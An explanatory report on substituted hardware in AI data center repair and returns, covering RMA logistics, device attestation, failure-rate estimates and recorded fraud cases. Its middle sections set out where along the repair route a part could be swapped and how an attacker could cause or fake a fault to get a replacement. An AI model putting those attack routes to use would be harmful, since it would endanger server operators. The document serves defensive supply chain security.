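# Substituted Parts in Server Repair, Returns and On-Site Service

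## How servers are repaired and how their parts prove their identity

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, and a data center is a building that houses servers, often thousands of them. The servers that train and run AI models contain ordinary processors, memory modules, drives and network cards, and usually several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. All of these parts sometimes fail, and technicians usually replace a failed part on site instead of repairing it there. Manufacturers design many parts to be replaced this way, and these are known as field-replaceable units. After a repair, the server therefore usually contains a part that was not in it when the operator, the company that runs the server, first checked it.

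A substituted part is one that someone has installed in place of the part the operator believes it received. The installer may not know about the substitution. Operators can check parts through attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and its firmware (the software stored in the device) and another system checks the statement. However, attestation works by detecting changes, and every repair changes the server.

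### From fault to restocked spare

When a GPU board fails in a DGX, one of NVIDIA's own AI servers, the operator's monitoring software reports errors, and somebody opens a ticket in the operator's repair system and then a case with NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's support guide, before anything ships, a support engineer checks that the customer has paid for cover and troubleshoots the fault. NVIDIA starts an RMA only if the engineer agrees that the part needs replacing. An RMA, or return merchandise authorization, is the vendor's permission to return a failed part for repair, credit or exchange, though people in the trade use the term for the whole process. If another company built the server, NVIDIA helps to diagnose a faulty GPU, but the customer must arrange the replacement with that company, under NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025).

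At this point the failed board is still in the operator's machine, and its replacement is in a spares pool, the stock of replacement parts that a vendor, a service contractor or the operator holds. The replacement usually ships before the failed board is returned, so that an expensive machine doesn't stand idle. Under NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), the company ships a replacement within one business day of approving the RMA, and may do so before it receives the failed part. Customers can pay for replacement within four hours under NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services*, which the company provides through more than 50 service centers around the world. In some countries an agent does this work in NVIDIA's name. The replacement thus goes from a parts depot, which may or may not belong to the manufacturer, to a courier and then to the operator's receiving dock.

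A DGX customer can also buy spares from distributors and authorized resellers and keep them on site, and is then responsible for managing them. The repair itself involves no depot or courier, but the part may have been in a storeroom for months before it was needed.

Who installs a replacement board depends on the part and the contract. Operators' own staff replace some components, and in its DGX GB200 manual NVIDIA tells them to use only the replacement it supplied. For other components, NVIDIA may send an engineer, but only once the operator has the part. The operator therefore keeps the new board from delivery until the engineer arrives, then hands it over. During the visit the engineer, who may work for an agent, handles both the old and new boards.

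NVIDIA sends packaging, a return label and instructions with the replacement, and the customer has ten days from delivery to hand the failed board to the carrier. If the customer misses that deadline, NVIDIA treats the replacement as a purchase and sends an invoice. An operator may therefore have two boards of the same description for up to ten days, with the replacement running in the machine and the failed one on a shelf. Some failed parts are never returned, because NVIDIA sells a retention service to customers who cannot give up components that might still hold sensitive data.

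According to NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023), a guide for an earlier family of data center GPUs, a returned board is examined to reproduce the customer's fault and find its root cause. If the board is worth saving, a workshop repairs and tests it, and it becomes a refurbished part, which is a used or returned part put back into stock after testing or repair. NVIDIA's DGX terms let the company use "new or refurbished parts or units" for repairs at its sole discretion, so a board that failed for one customer can later be used as a replacement for another.

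The largest operators run much of this loop themselves, using retired machines as well as failed ones. *What we've learned in 10 years of data center circularity*, by Gassmann and Ellis, describes how Google dismantles decommissioned servers and returns their components to inventory, reuses them or sells them. Google harvested more than 7.5 million components in 2025 for its build, upgrade and spares programs, according to its *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a charity that promotes reuse in industry, reports that refurbished stock made up 75% of the components Google's spares program used in 2015. Google's *Our operations* gives a figure of 44% for 2024, but this covers new builds and upgrades as well as maintenance, so the two figures do not show a decline. Amazon runs similar hubs, where technicians inspect, repair and test GPUs, memory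 modules and the company's own Nitro cards. Amazon says it then ships these parts back to data centers. In 2024, 13% of Amazon's spare parts came from its own reuse inventory, according to Amazon (2024).

Used parts are therefore normal in repaired servers, and an operator that treated every one as suspect would have trouble keeping its machines running. The operator needs each part's chain of custody, the record of who held it, where and when. In the DGX case, that record has to cover the depot, the courier, the receiving dock and the engineer. For a refurbished board, it should also cover the workshop and the machine the board came from.

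### Three kinds of substitution

*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists counterfeiting, unauthorized production, tampering and theft among the risks to a hardware supply chain. In a repair, these risks lead to three kinds of substituted part. The first is a counterfeit, which is passed off as the product of a maker who did not build it. The second is a genuine part that somebody has altered by changing its firmware or adding hardware. The third is a genuine part whose history somebody has concealed: a used part sold as new, a stolen part, or a failed part returned to stock without repair.

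A single delivery can contain both counterfeit parts and malware. Diamond and colleagues describe a plausible case, invented for teaching, in which a company buys replacement servers from a reseller it has dealt with before. To avoid downtime in working hours, staff install the servers at night and at weekends with help from the reseller's technicians. The new servers turn out to be 25% slower than the old ones, and then the security team sees them contacting addresses in countries where the company has no business. The reseller finds counterfeit components in the servers and in part of its own warehouse stock, and a laboratory finds malware embedded in them. Nobody caught the problem on delivery, and the clues came from slow performance and odd network traffic after the servers had gone into service.

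Concealed history is the hardest of the three to define, since there may be nothing wrong with the part itself. Under the definition in NIST's guide, quoted by Eclypsium, a firmware security company that took part in the project, a delivered device has integrity if it is genuine and all changes to it "were authorized and expected". Provenance is the device's full history, from its creation through its owners, including any changes inside it. A stolen GPU with its original firmware could pass an integrity test even though nobody can show its provenance. The operator has reason to care even if the part works perfectly, because it may be nearly worn out and an unknown person has had unsupervised access to it for an unknown time.

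Such gaps arise easily in the resale market. Google resold 2.6 million components in 2025, according to Daoud (2026) in *What Google's latest report means for ITAD* (ITAD is the trade in disposing of old IT equipment). Daoud would like future reports to cover how anyone tracks those components after they leave Google's custody. A resold part becomes a substituted one only when somebody passes it off as something else.

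### Attestation in four steps

A serial number on a label proves little, because anybody with a label printer can copy it. Attestation relies instead on a secret that never leaves the chip.

The procedure starts in the factory. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), published by the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares designs for data center hardware, describes a scheme in which each device holds a random secret and derives a pair of keys from it. The device uses the private key, which never leaves it, to sign data, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. A factory machine can generate the secret and load it into the chip, which is faster on a production line, but the project recommends that the device generate its own, because somebody could have copied a secret that has existed outside the chip.

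Next the maker signs a certificate, a short document stating that this public key belongs to a device the maker provisioned. A buyer who knows the maker's own public key can then recognize any of its devices. This check depends on the maker signing certificates only for real devices, so the Open Compute Project wants the number of signed certificates audited.

The remaining steps take place in the data center. The verifier, which is the system that checks the device, sends it a challenge containing a fresh random number. The device answers with a signed statement of its identity and its firmware measurements, which are short fingerprints computed from the code that change if the code changes. In practice, a second key, which the identity key certifies, signs the statement. The random number stops an impostor from replaying an old answer. An impostor can copy a genuine device's certificate,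 which is public, but cannot sign the new challenge without the matching private key. SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, is a common standard for these messages inside a server.

Some part of the device has to take the measurements, and nothing measures that part. Engineers call it the root of trust, the chip or circuit whose key and behavior the rest of the attestation relies on. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the reference model that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues use the term for components that produce no evidence about themselves, so somebody else, typically the manufacturer, must vouch for them. A modern server has several roots of trust. The Open Compute Project describes a main one for the machine and another on every peripheral, and a repair can replace any of them.

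Finally, the verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the statement with expected values, such as a list of permitted devices and the fingerprints of known good firmware. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes a version of this in production. For each machine, Google keeps a signed policy that lists every root of trust the machine should contain, with its unique identity, location in the machine, firmware version and expected measurements. The software that assigns jobs sends no work or user data to a machine that does not match its policy.

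Whether attestation detects a substituted part depends on which of the three kinds it is. A counterfeit should fail because it has no certificate from the maker, but many types of part cannot attest at all. Altered firmware should give the wrong measurement if the root of trust measures that piece of firmware, but an extra chip on the board may not change any measurement. A genuine part with a concealed history passes. Its key and certificate are real, its firmware may be correct, and a maker's certificate records where a device came from but not where it has been since.

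### Enrollment, and the trouble with repairs

An operator can reduce that last gap by having its verifier trust only specific devices, whose keys it holds, rather than every device a given manufacturer vouches for. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish these two rules and think the narrower one often matters, because someone with physical possession of a device can attack it in ways that a remote attacker cannot, so a device on the operator's own premises may deserve trust when an identical one elsewhere does not. An engineer can swap one genuine board for another without raising an alarm under the broader rule, but every swap raises an alarm under the narrower one.

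The narrow rule requires enrollment, which means recording a device's identity with the verifier for the first time. After a repair, the operator must enroll the new part, which is called re-enrollment. The identity can come from outside the machine, for instance from the manufacturer's list or from a platform certificate, a signed document that ties a machine to its components. It can also come from the machine itself, in which case the verifier accepts whatever identity the device shows at first contact and afterwards checks only that it stays the same. This practice is known as trust on first use. The Open Compute Project includes it among the common ways to establish trust, alone or combined with others such as a certificate from a known vendor.

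Trust on first use takes little effort and catches later changes. But if the part had already been substituted before first contact, the verifier records the wrong identity as the right one, then raises an alarm when somebody installs the correct part. An operator takes this risk once with a new server and again with each repair, because each repair brings another first contact.

When a board is replaced, the verifier finds one identity missing and another in its place, whether the engineer fitted the board the manufacturer sent or a different one. Only information about the repair can distinguish the two cases. At Google, the fleet management software keeps a model of the hardware each machine should contain, updates it when a repair swaps parts, and generates a new signed policy from it. Google revokes the old policy at the same time, because a verifier that still used it might accept the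 removed part if it came back. If the update does not arrive, a legitimate replacement fails attestation and the machine gets no work, but an update containing the wrong board's identity lets that board pass.

Staff also have good reason to expect a mismatch to be innocent. Google reports that most of its attestation failures come from bugs in software rollouts, and a mismatch an hour after an engineer's visit looks like a repair that hasn't been recorded yet. It is therefore tempting to enroll whatever is in the machine and close the ticket.

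The value of the check therefore depends heavily on where the expected identity came from, which Google's account does not cover. If the manufacturer sent it to the operator separately, before the board left the depot, the verifier can check the board against an independent value. If the engineer read the identity off the board after fitting it, or software copied it from the machine's own report, the board supplied both its statement and the value the verifier compares it with, so the two will match whichever board was fitted.

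## Where a part can be swapped, and how often the chance arises

If the manufacturer sent a board's identity separately from the board, the operator would detect a swap by a courier's employee, but not a chip that somebody in the repair workshop had added before the board entered stock. An operator therefore needs to know where on the route somebody could tamper with a part, and what that person could know about the machine the part is going to.

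### From the workshop bench to the return label

The vendor's repair depot offers the best technical access. Technicians there, who may work for a contractor, can keep a board on the bench for days, and they have the equipment to replace chips and load firmware. They can see from the RMA case which customer returned the board, but they usually can't know who will get it next, because it goes into stock first. The depot should have a log of the fault, the repair, the firmware and the test results, but the operator who later receives the board may never see it.

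Once the board is in refurbished stock, warehouse staff can tamper with it, as could everyone who had it before. The previous customer, who is easy to forget, may have had the board unsupervised for years and could have returned it altered, or returned a different one with the right label. Neither that customer nor the warehouse staff can normally tell who will receive the board. The stock entry should link it to its old serial number and repair log, but a workshop can break that link by fitting a new label or building one working board out of two.

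A regional parts depot holds the board until it is needed for an RMA. The depot's staff and contractors can reach every box, but a box isn't assigned to a customer until somebody allocates it to a case. After that, the label shows the destination, but four-hour replacement leaves little time to prepare a swap. However, a depot can only promise four hours to nearby customers, so staff who know the local data centers can guess where a certain type of board will end up. When staff pick a board, they should record its serial number against the RMA, which creates the first record connecting that board with the customer.

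Couriers see the customer's name and address but seldom learn which machine the part is for. *CAPEC-522*, an entry in the public catalog of attack patterns kept by the US research nonprofit MITRE, covers this stage of delivery. The attacker studies how a product ships and where it is stored, then replaces a component before the product reaches the customer. MITRE recommends vetted and insured couriers, tamper-evident packaging and inspection on arrival. Tracking scans and a signature record where the parcel was, but only the seals and packaging can show whether anybody opened it.

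A part may sit in the operator's spares room for months, and everyone with a key knows which company will use it. Which machine it goes into depends on what fails next. If the shelf holds twenty identical boards and the technician takes any one of them, a person who altered one board can't get it into a chosen server unless they also choose which board is taken. The operator controls the records for this room, which are the delivery scan, the stock ledger and the door logs.

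The visiting engineer is the only person on the route who knows exactly which machine the board is for, handles the old and new boards together, and has the server open. The work order should list the serial numbers of the boards removed and installed, but the engineer may well be the person who writes them down. Door logs, camera footage and the server's inventory after the restart can support or contradict the work order.

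On the return journey, the operator's staff, the courier and the depot all handle the removed board. A swap at this stage can't harm the server the board came from, but someone could keep a repairable board and send back a worthless one, or send back an altered board that ends up in another customer's server. Whoever does this knows where the board came from but not where it will go. The main records are the return tracking and the vendor's inspection on receipt, and they help only if the vendor compares the board itself, not just its label, with the one it expected.

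### Substitution for profit and substitution with a target

In bulk substitution, a seller passes off counterfeit or worn parts as new, makes money on every sale and has no reason to care who the buyer is. The seller needs volume, so refurbished stock, resale and returns are better suited to this than a single engineer's visit. The parts only have to work until the payment clears. Many of them are likely to have the same false label or missing chip, so an operator that inspects a sample of its deliveries has a fair chance of finding a substituted part.

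Targeted substitution is much harder. An attacker who wants to access or disrupt a particular company's systems has to get the part into them. The requirements MITRE lists include physical access, advanced knowledge of the system's design and the ability to make replacement hardware. The replacement has to do the original part's job as well as its hidden one. One such part may be enough, and checking only a sample of parts would probably miss it.

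Even so, the attacker may not need to know which parcel is going to the victim. Suppose one customer draws 10% of the boards in a shared spares pool, and an attacker plants ten altered boards there. If boards leave the pool at random, the chance that at least one reaches that customer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. About nine of the ten will go to other customers, and the attacker risks one of them noticing something. That risk disappears if the victim has its own spares pool, as Google and Amazon do, because every board used in a repair then goes into one of the victim's machines. The attacker may not need to reach a particular machine either, because a large training job spreads one model over many servers.

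### Getting a good part replaced

An attacker can also create the need for a replacement. Another MITRE entry, CAPEC-534, covers tricking or forcing a victim into replacing a good component with a corrupted one. In its example, the attacker builds a network card that works normally but has hidden functions, then emails the victim that the existing card is faulty and a replacement is free. The victim orders the new card and removes the working one. MITRE rates this attack as low in likelihood and high in severity.

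The email lets the attacker choose the victim and deliver the part without using a depot. Normally the customer reports a fault before a replacement is offered, so anyone who checks for a fault report should notice that the free card doesn't have one.

A fault inside the machine is harder to recognize as a trick. An attacker who can damage a part, or make the monitoring software report errors, can get the operator to open a genuine case and the vendor to approve a genuine RMA, so the paperwork is in order. Causing the fault lets the attacker choose the machine and, roughly, the day. The attacker still has to control a later step, such as the delivery or the visit, because otherwise the operator receives a good part from the vendor.

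If the fault was fake, the vendor's workshop may find nothing wrong with the returned part, but this also happens for innocent reasons. An AI server has more than 100 replaceable parts, according to *고장 난 GPU, AI가 먼저 원인 찾는다⋯구글, 서버 수리시간 18% 단축* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the software Google uses to diagnose broken servers. One bad part can set off alarms in several others. When two GPUs disappear together, the more likely cause is a switch chip they share. A technician who replaces the wrong part has to repeat hours of tests, and a healthy part goes back to the vendor. A single healthy return is weak evidence of a trick, although a run of them from one machine or one engineer would deserve a closer look.

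### How many GPUs fail in a year

The most widely quoted failure figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained its Llama 3 models. During 54 days of training the largest one, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions. It attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the high-bandwidth memory packaged with them. The cluster had up to 16,384 GPUs, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). If each of these 220 faults hit a different GPU, they affected about 1.3% of the GPUs in 54 days, equivalent to about 9% a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have roughly 9,000 faults a year, or 25 a day.

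Meta's table attributes 148 of the 419 interruptions to faulty GPUs and gives this as 30.1%, but 30.1% of 419 is 126. The counts add up to 419 only with 148, so 148 is probably correct. With 126, the estimate would be about 8%.

Meta counted interruptions to a job, and many of these faults clear without a new part, so the 9,000 is an upper bound on the replacements they would cause. Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The GPU driver gave an error code for ten of them, and the listed remedy for every one of those codes is to restart the job, reset the GPU or reboot the server. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs. On the H100s, recovery mechanisms dealt with 92% of the memory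 errors that ordinary error correction could not fix, for instance by switching from a faulty row of memory to a spare one. Delta's engineers replace a GPU when that switch fails repeatedly.

GPU replacements were rare at Delta. Zeoli (2026) counts six in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, or 0.36% a year for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. These rates are uncertain because they are based on so few replacements. Cui and colleagues also report that Delta's GPUs were busy only about half the time, whereas a company training a large model would use its GPUs more heavily.

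Meta has published newer figures, but they also count failures and interruptions, not replacements. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory and faulty GPU computation caused 205 of the 678 interruptions. With eight GPUs to a server, those two causes produced about 3 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, a third of the Llama 3 rate. Part of the improvement came from taking misbehaving GPUs out of service early, which prevents interruptions but not necessarily repairs. The count can also include the same server many times, as Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

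The rate of interruptions from all causes has hardly changed. The Llama 3 figures work out at about one per 51,000 GPU hours. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one per 47,000 GPU hours for recent training runs on Meta's newest large cluster, since improved to one per more than 54,000. For planning, *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) assumes that a tray holding two GPUs fails once every 20,000 hours. Its model includes failures that software fixes by itself as well as those that need a repair ticket.

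| Source | What it counts | Per year in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Interruptions from faulty GPUs and GPU memory | About 9,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions from GPU memory and GPU computation | About 3,000 |
| Lee and colleagues | Interruptions from all causes, at the improved rate | About 16,000 |
| Quirk and colleagues | Failures of two-GPU trays | About 22,000 |
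| Zeoli | GPUs physically replaced at Delta | 360 to 820 |

Only the Delta row counts replacements, and it comes from a small, lightly used system. A busy cluster probably has between several hundred and several thousand GPUs replaced a year. IBM's failure rates suggest the upper part of that range. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many failures needed repair by the vendor. If those are percentages of servers, a cluster of 12,500 eight-GPU servers would have 3,000 to 7,500 hardware failures a year, though not all of them in GPUs.

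### What the estimate leaves out

The 9,000 figure covers only GPUs and their memory. It omits the drives, ordinary memory modules, network cards, optics and power supplies that technicians also replace. In the Llama 3 table, switches, cables and server parts other than GPUs caused another 56 interruptions, equivalent to about 2,300 a year in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The true number of repairs is probably higher, because the table counts only failures that interrupted a job, and a server with two power supplies keeps running when one fails.

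Failures also vary over time and between machines. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% as engineers dealt with recurring problems. A new cluster may therefore need many of its replacements while its staff are still learning the repair process. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. An excluded server does not always have broken hardware, but someone who can read a list of exclusions has a good idea of where the next repair will be.

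How much this matters depends on the share of replacement parts that somebody has substituted, which can't be determined from failure statistics. If that share is one in 10,000, the chance of installing at least one substituted part in a year is about 59% with 9,000 replacements and about 5% with 500. This calculation suits bulk substitution, where bad parts turn up more or less at random.

A targeted attacker who can use any server in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs can wait for a repair, because even at Delta's rates technicians would replace a GPU once or twice a day. But a particular server with eight GPUs would have a GPU or memory fault only about every 16 months at the Llama 3 rate, and would need a new GPU only once in 15 to 35 years at Delta's rates. An attacker who needs that server therefore has the strongest reason to cause or fake a fault.

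## Recorded cases of substitution through repair, returns and refurbishing

People have used most of these routes before, usually to make money at the expense of shops, phone makers and network equipment makers. The exception is a 1960s spying case that relied on a repairman's visit.

### Swaps on the customer's premises

In 1963 the staff of the Soviet embassy in Washington were tired of copying documents by hand and asked Xerox about renting a photocopier. According to Adams (1996), *Spy in the copier gave CIA its coup*, American spies heard about the request, and a Xerox engineer named Ray Zoppoth suggested hiding a camera in the machine. TechRadar's *The CIA's most ridiculous Cold War spy weapon was a Xerox photocopier* describes a battery-powered home-movie camera with a zoom lens, pointed at the mirror that reflects each page onto the copier's drum. A visiting repairman installed it.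 Security was too tight for him to walk out with papers, but he had a good reason to open the copier, both to fit the camera and to change its film. The CIA saw almost everything the embassy copied for most of the decade. The public learned of the operation in March 1996.

The copier was genuine and went on making copies. Anyone who compared its serial number with Xerox's records would have found a match.

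In early 2011, thieves similarly replaced 88 card terminals in 80 stores of Michaels, an American craft chain, with counterfeits that recorded card numbers and PINs, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced To Three Years In Prison* (2018). Each counterfeit had a wireless link, so the thieves could collect the data without opening the terminal again. They took about 94,000 card numbers between February and April, then made bank cards and withdrew cash from hundreds of accounts.

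Banks noticed the problem before Michaels did, and reported tens of thousands of fraudulent transactions affecting people who had shopped at the breached stores (Kitten, 2012, *Michaels Breach*). Michaels then checked 7,200 terminals in 964 stores and found fewer than 90 bad ones, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2011), a nonprofit that keeps a list of data breaches. Just over 1% of the terminals were bad, and more than nine stores in ten had none. If Michaels had inspected 50 terminals chosen at random, it would have had a better than even chance of missing every counterfeit.

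The swapped terminals were in use for about three months. Michaels warned customers who had paid by debit card from February 8 to May 6, according to Security Magazine's *Michaels Stores Warns of Security Breach* (2011), while the settlement in *In re Michaels Stores Pin Pad Litigation* covers January 1 to May 12. The group stole more than $600,000 from customers, according to Dissent's *Thief Who Swiped 94,000 Credit Card Numbers At Michaels Stores* (2021). One member was sentenced to 51 months in prison in 2021, ten years after the thefts.

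According to Scamicide (2015), a blog about fraud, the thieves got to the terminals by posing as service technicians. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention this, and Michaels said in May 2011 that it had no details of how the tampering happened. The case is therefore weak evidence that thieves use this trick, though under payment-industry rules, shops are supposed to guard against false technicians.

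A year later the bookseller Barnes & Noble found one altered PIN pad in each of 63 stores, according to its press release, reproduced in Engadget's *Over 60 Barnes & Noble locations victims of PIN pad tampering* (2012). The company found them around September 14, 2012, during maintenance and inspection, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2012). WBUR (2012) reported that it disconnected the pads in all of its nearly 700 stores that day. The affected stores were in nine states. Criminals had planted bugs in the pads that captured card numbers and PINs.

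Finding one altered pad per store looks more like the work of somebody who visited each store, or already worked there, than a problem in the supply chain. Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Damballa told Dark Reading, a security news site, that this pattern didn't "smell of a supply chain problem". If 63 altered pads had gone at random from a shared warehouse to 700 similar stores, the chance that no store received two would be only about 6%, and lower still if the warehouse shipped pads by the box. An operator that finds several bad boards could check whether they are concentrated at one site, because a bad shipment would tend to put them together.

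### False returns to Apple and Cisco

The embassy and the two retailers received bad equipment. In return fraud, the manufacturer supplies a good part and receives a bad one, or nothing, in exchange.

Between May 2017 and September 2019, Haotian Sun, Pengfei Xue and others submitted more than 6,000 fake iPhones for repair, hoping that Apple would exchange them for genuine ones. The Department of Justice's *Multimillion Dollar Scheme to Defraud Apple Inc. out of 6,000 iPhones* describes how the fakes came from Hong Kong to rented mailboxes around Washington. The group took the phones, which had false serial numbers or IMEI numbers (which identify a phone to a mobile network), to Apple stores and authorized repairers. They tried to get phones worth about $3.8 million, and Apple lost more than $2.5 million. A jury convicted Sun and Xue in February 2024, and the judge later sentenced Sun to 57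 months in prison and Xue to 54.

Cisco, which makes network equipment, has lost parts to several groups in this way. Iheanyi Chinasa built counterfeit Cisco equipment, according to the Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison for Defrauding Cisco Systems* (2011). He or a partner, Robert Chambliss, would report a fault in a product under warranty, receive a replacement and send back a counterfeit as the failed part. The court ordered the two to repay about $18.8 million. Craig Stanland owned or controlled 18 service contracts and made hundreds of requests under false names from October 2012 until his arrest a year later. He sent back either nothing or another maker's parts, according to the Daily Voice, a local news site.

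Vaughn Simon fraudulently obtained replacement hardware from Cisco without a counterfeit or a contract. According to the IRS's *Texas man sentenced for defrauding Cisco Systems and other companies* (2022), he obtained real serial numbers for other people's equipment, then reported faults under false identities. He knew how to describe faults that troubleshooting wouldn't fix. Cisco shipped replacements before receiving the failed parts, which Simon never sent because he had never owned them. Between November 2014 and June 2017, he and two partners made 284 claims to Cisco, of which 209 succeeded, and they sold the hardware, worth more than $1.7 million. A support engineer's questions are therefore a weak defense against somebody who has learned the right answers. Cisco's own investigators eventually spotted the fraud and contacted the FBI.

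Prosecutors accused three people at a firm called Synergy Communications of using more than 21 invented companies and 80 false names to get Cisco replacements between January 2003 and July 2005, according to eWeek. Channel Insider's *Cisco Loses Over $10M in Two Cases of Channel Fraud* describes an FBI complaint against Michael Daly, who allegedly made 700 service requests and rented mailboxes in 39 states. In the other case, a man named Kyereme told the FBI that a computer reseller gave him a list of the parts it wanted and that he ordered them from Cisco as replacements.

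The announcements about Apple and Chinasa don't report that any fake went back into stock and reached another customer. The Cisco hardware that Simon sold did reach other buyers, but it was genuine hardware with a concealed history.

### Old equipment sold as new

Onur Aksoy ran the largest of the resale schemes. His companies took in more than $100 million from Cisco equipment that suppliers in China and Hong Kong had altered, according to the Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024). Most of the devices were older, cheaper Cisco models, some of which earlier owners had sold or thrown away. The counterfeiters used false labels, boxes and documents to make them look like new, more expensive models.

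Cisco's software included checks to authenticate the hardware, and the counterfeiters often added components to get around them. Because the counterfeiters had the equipment that ran these checks, they had plenty of opportunity to interfere. Attestation to a separate verifier would be harder to get around, but Aksoy's case shows that people will add hardware to a board just to defeat a check, even when all they want is a higher price.

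Hospitals, schools and the armed forces used the devices. Investigators found them in classified information systems and in systems that supported fighter jets. The devices often failed, sometimes costing a user tens of thousands of dollars. The department reported no hidden function for spying on users.

The authorities knew about Aksoy for years. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, and Cisco sent him seven letters telling him to stop. He had his lawyer answer at least two of the letters with forged documents. The counterfeiters split shipments into smaller parcels, and he gave customs a false name. He sold through at least 19 companies and about 25 Amazon and eBay storefronts, so a buyer who had heard about one could easily have bought from another. Agents searched his warehouse in July 2021 and took 1,156 devices. Besides the prison term, Aksoy agreed to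 repay Cisco $100 million.

Used hard drives are easier to disguise. In early 2025, buyers of supposedly new Seagate drives, many of them models for servers, found that the drives had already run for thousands of hours. Somebody had reset their SMART values, the standard record of a drive's use. Seagate's server drives also keep a second log, called FARM, which the fraudsters had not managed to reset, according to *Hard disk fraud*, one of several reports by the German technology news site Heise. Official Seagate dealers had sold some of these drives.

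By the time Heise published *Hard disk fraud: Details of the Seagate investigation*, more than 250 readers had reported such drives. Their origin is disputed. Seagate thought most had belonged to computer makers or a cloud provider, which had sold them legally as used. Heise believes they probably came from people in China who had used them to earn Chia, a cryptocurrency that rewards disk space, and estimates that about a million drives left that network when it stopped paying.

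In May 2025, Malaysian officials and Seagate's security staff raided a storeroom outside Kuala Lumpur where six men were resetting, cleaning and relabeling drives. They seized almost 700 Seagate drives, according to Heise's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives*. The workshop earned thousands of dollars a month, and some of its drives had labels for more expensive models. A sales manager had noticed that the prices were too low, and Seagate bought one of the drives to confirm the fraud. The officials also found Western Digital and Toshiba drives, which have no second usage log. Buyers of those makes are therefore less likely to be able to prove that a drive is used, and the number of reports for them probably understates the problem.

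The fake graphics cards of 2026 are cruder in that they don't work. All of them imitate the RTX 4090, an NVIDIA gaming card. An American repairer received one that no test computer could recognize. Somebody had ground the markings off its GPU and memory chips and laser-engraved the right part numbers, according to Tom's Hardware. Heise's *Almost perfect forgery* identifies the GPU as an older model from NVIDIA's RTX 3000 series. In June a Chinese hardware dealer paid about $221 for a second-hand card with a plastic GPU glued to the board. The forger had given it a production date in 2030, according to TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026). In October a Russian repairer examined a board that a customer had bought for about $350 to repair. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* reports that its GPU and memory were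 dummies. The board had no cooler, so the customer could hardly have tested it before paying.

Cards like these would be noticed in a running server, but they could sit in a storeroom for a long time, because nobody finds out that a spare is empty until somebody switches it on.

### Repair and salvage of restricted GPUs in China

There is a market for the chips missing from such boards, and stripping cards to supply it leaves behind the kind of empty board a forger needs. One American repair shop often receives RTX 4090 cards stripped of their GPU and memory, according to a 2025 report by Tom's Hardware. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) includes an interview with a buyer in the United States who strips graphics cards and ships the GPUs to companies in China, in breach of US export law.

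In China, independent workshops repair NVIDIA's A100 and H100, two data center GPUs that the United States has barred from export to the country since 2022. About a dozen small companies did this work in 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers, and another could handle up to 200 chips a month. At full capacity, the two would repair 8,400 a year, close to the number of GPU faults a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have at the Llama 3 rate. The first company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per GPU, or about $1,400 to $2,800. Some of the GPUs had been running 24 hours a day for years.

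NVIDIA can't legally supply parts or replacements for these GPUs in China, so the workshops find parts elsewhere. Gamers Nexus met repairers who take working chips from dead boards and build cards with more memory than NVIDIA's own versions. Their customers know what they are buying, and nothing in the BNN Bloomberg report suggests that anyone has planted a malicious part. But a board from such a workshop may contain parts from several other boards, and NVIDIA has no record of the repair, so a later buyer may be unable to find out about it.

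### The claim that 15% of the Pentagon's spares are counterfeit

None of these cases shows how common substituted parts are. *Dangerous Fakes*, a BusinessWeek investigation by Grow, Tschang and colleagues (2008), cites one engineer, Robert Ernst, who led research into counterfeit parts for a Navy program on aging aircraft. He estimated that as many as 15% of the spare and replacement microchips the Pentagon bought were counterfeit. The article gives no data or method for this estimate. People often repeat the figure as the share of all the Pentagon's spare parts that are counterfeit, although Ernst gave it as an upper limit for microchips.

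In the same article, Brigadier General Patricia McQuistion, who commanded a major Pentagon purchasing center for electronic parts, thought that less than a quarter of 1% of what it bought was "compromised". Ernst's upper limit is 60 times hers. Neither was neutral, since Ernst wanted his superiors to act and McQuistion was answering for her own center's purchases. Ernst himself said that nobody knew how big the problem was.

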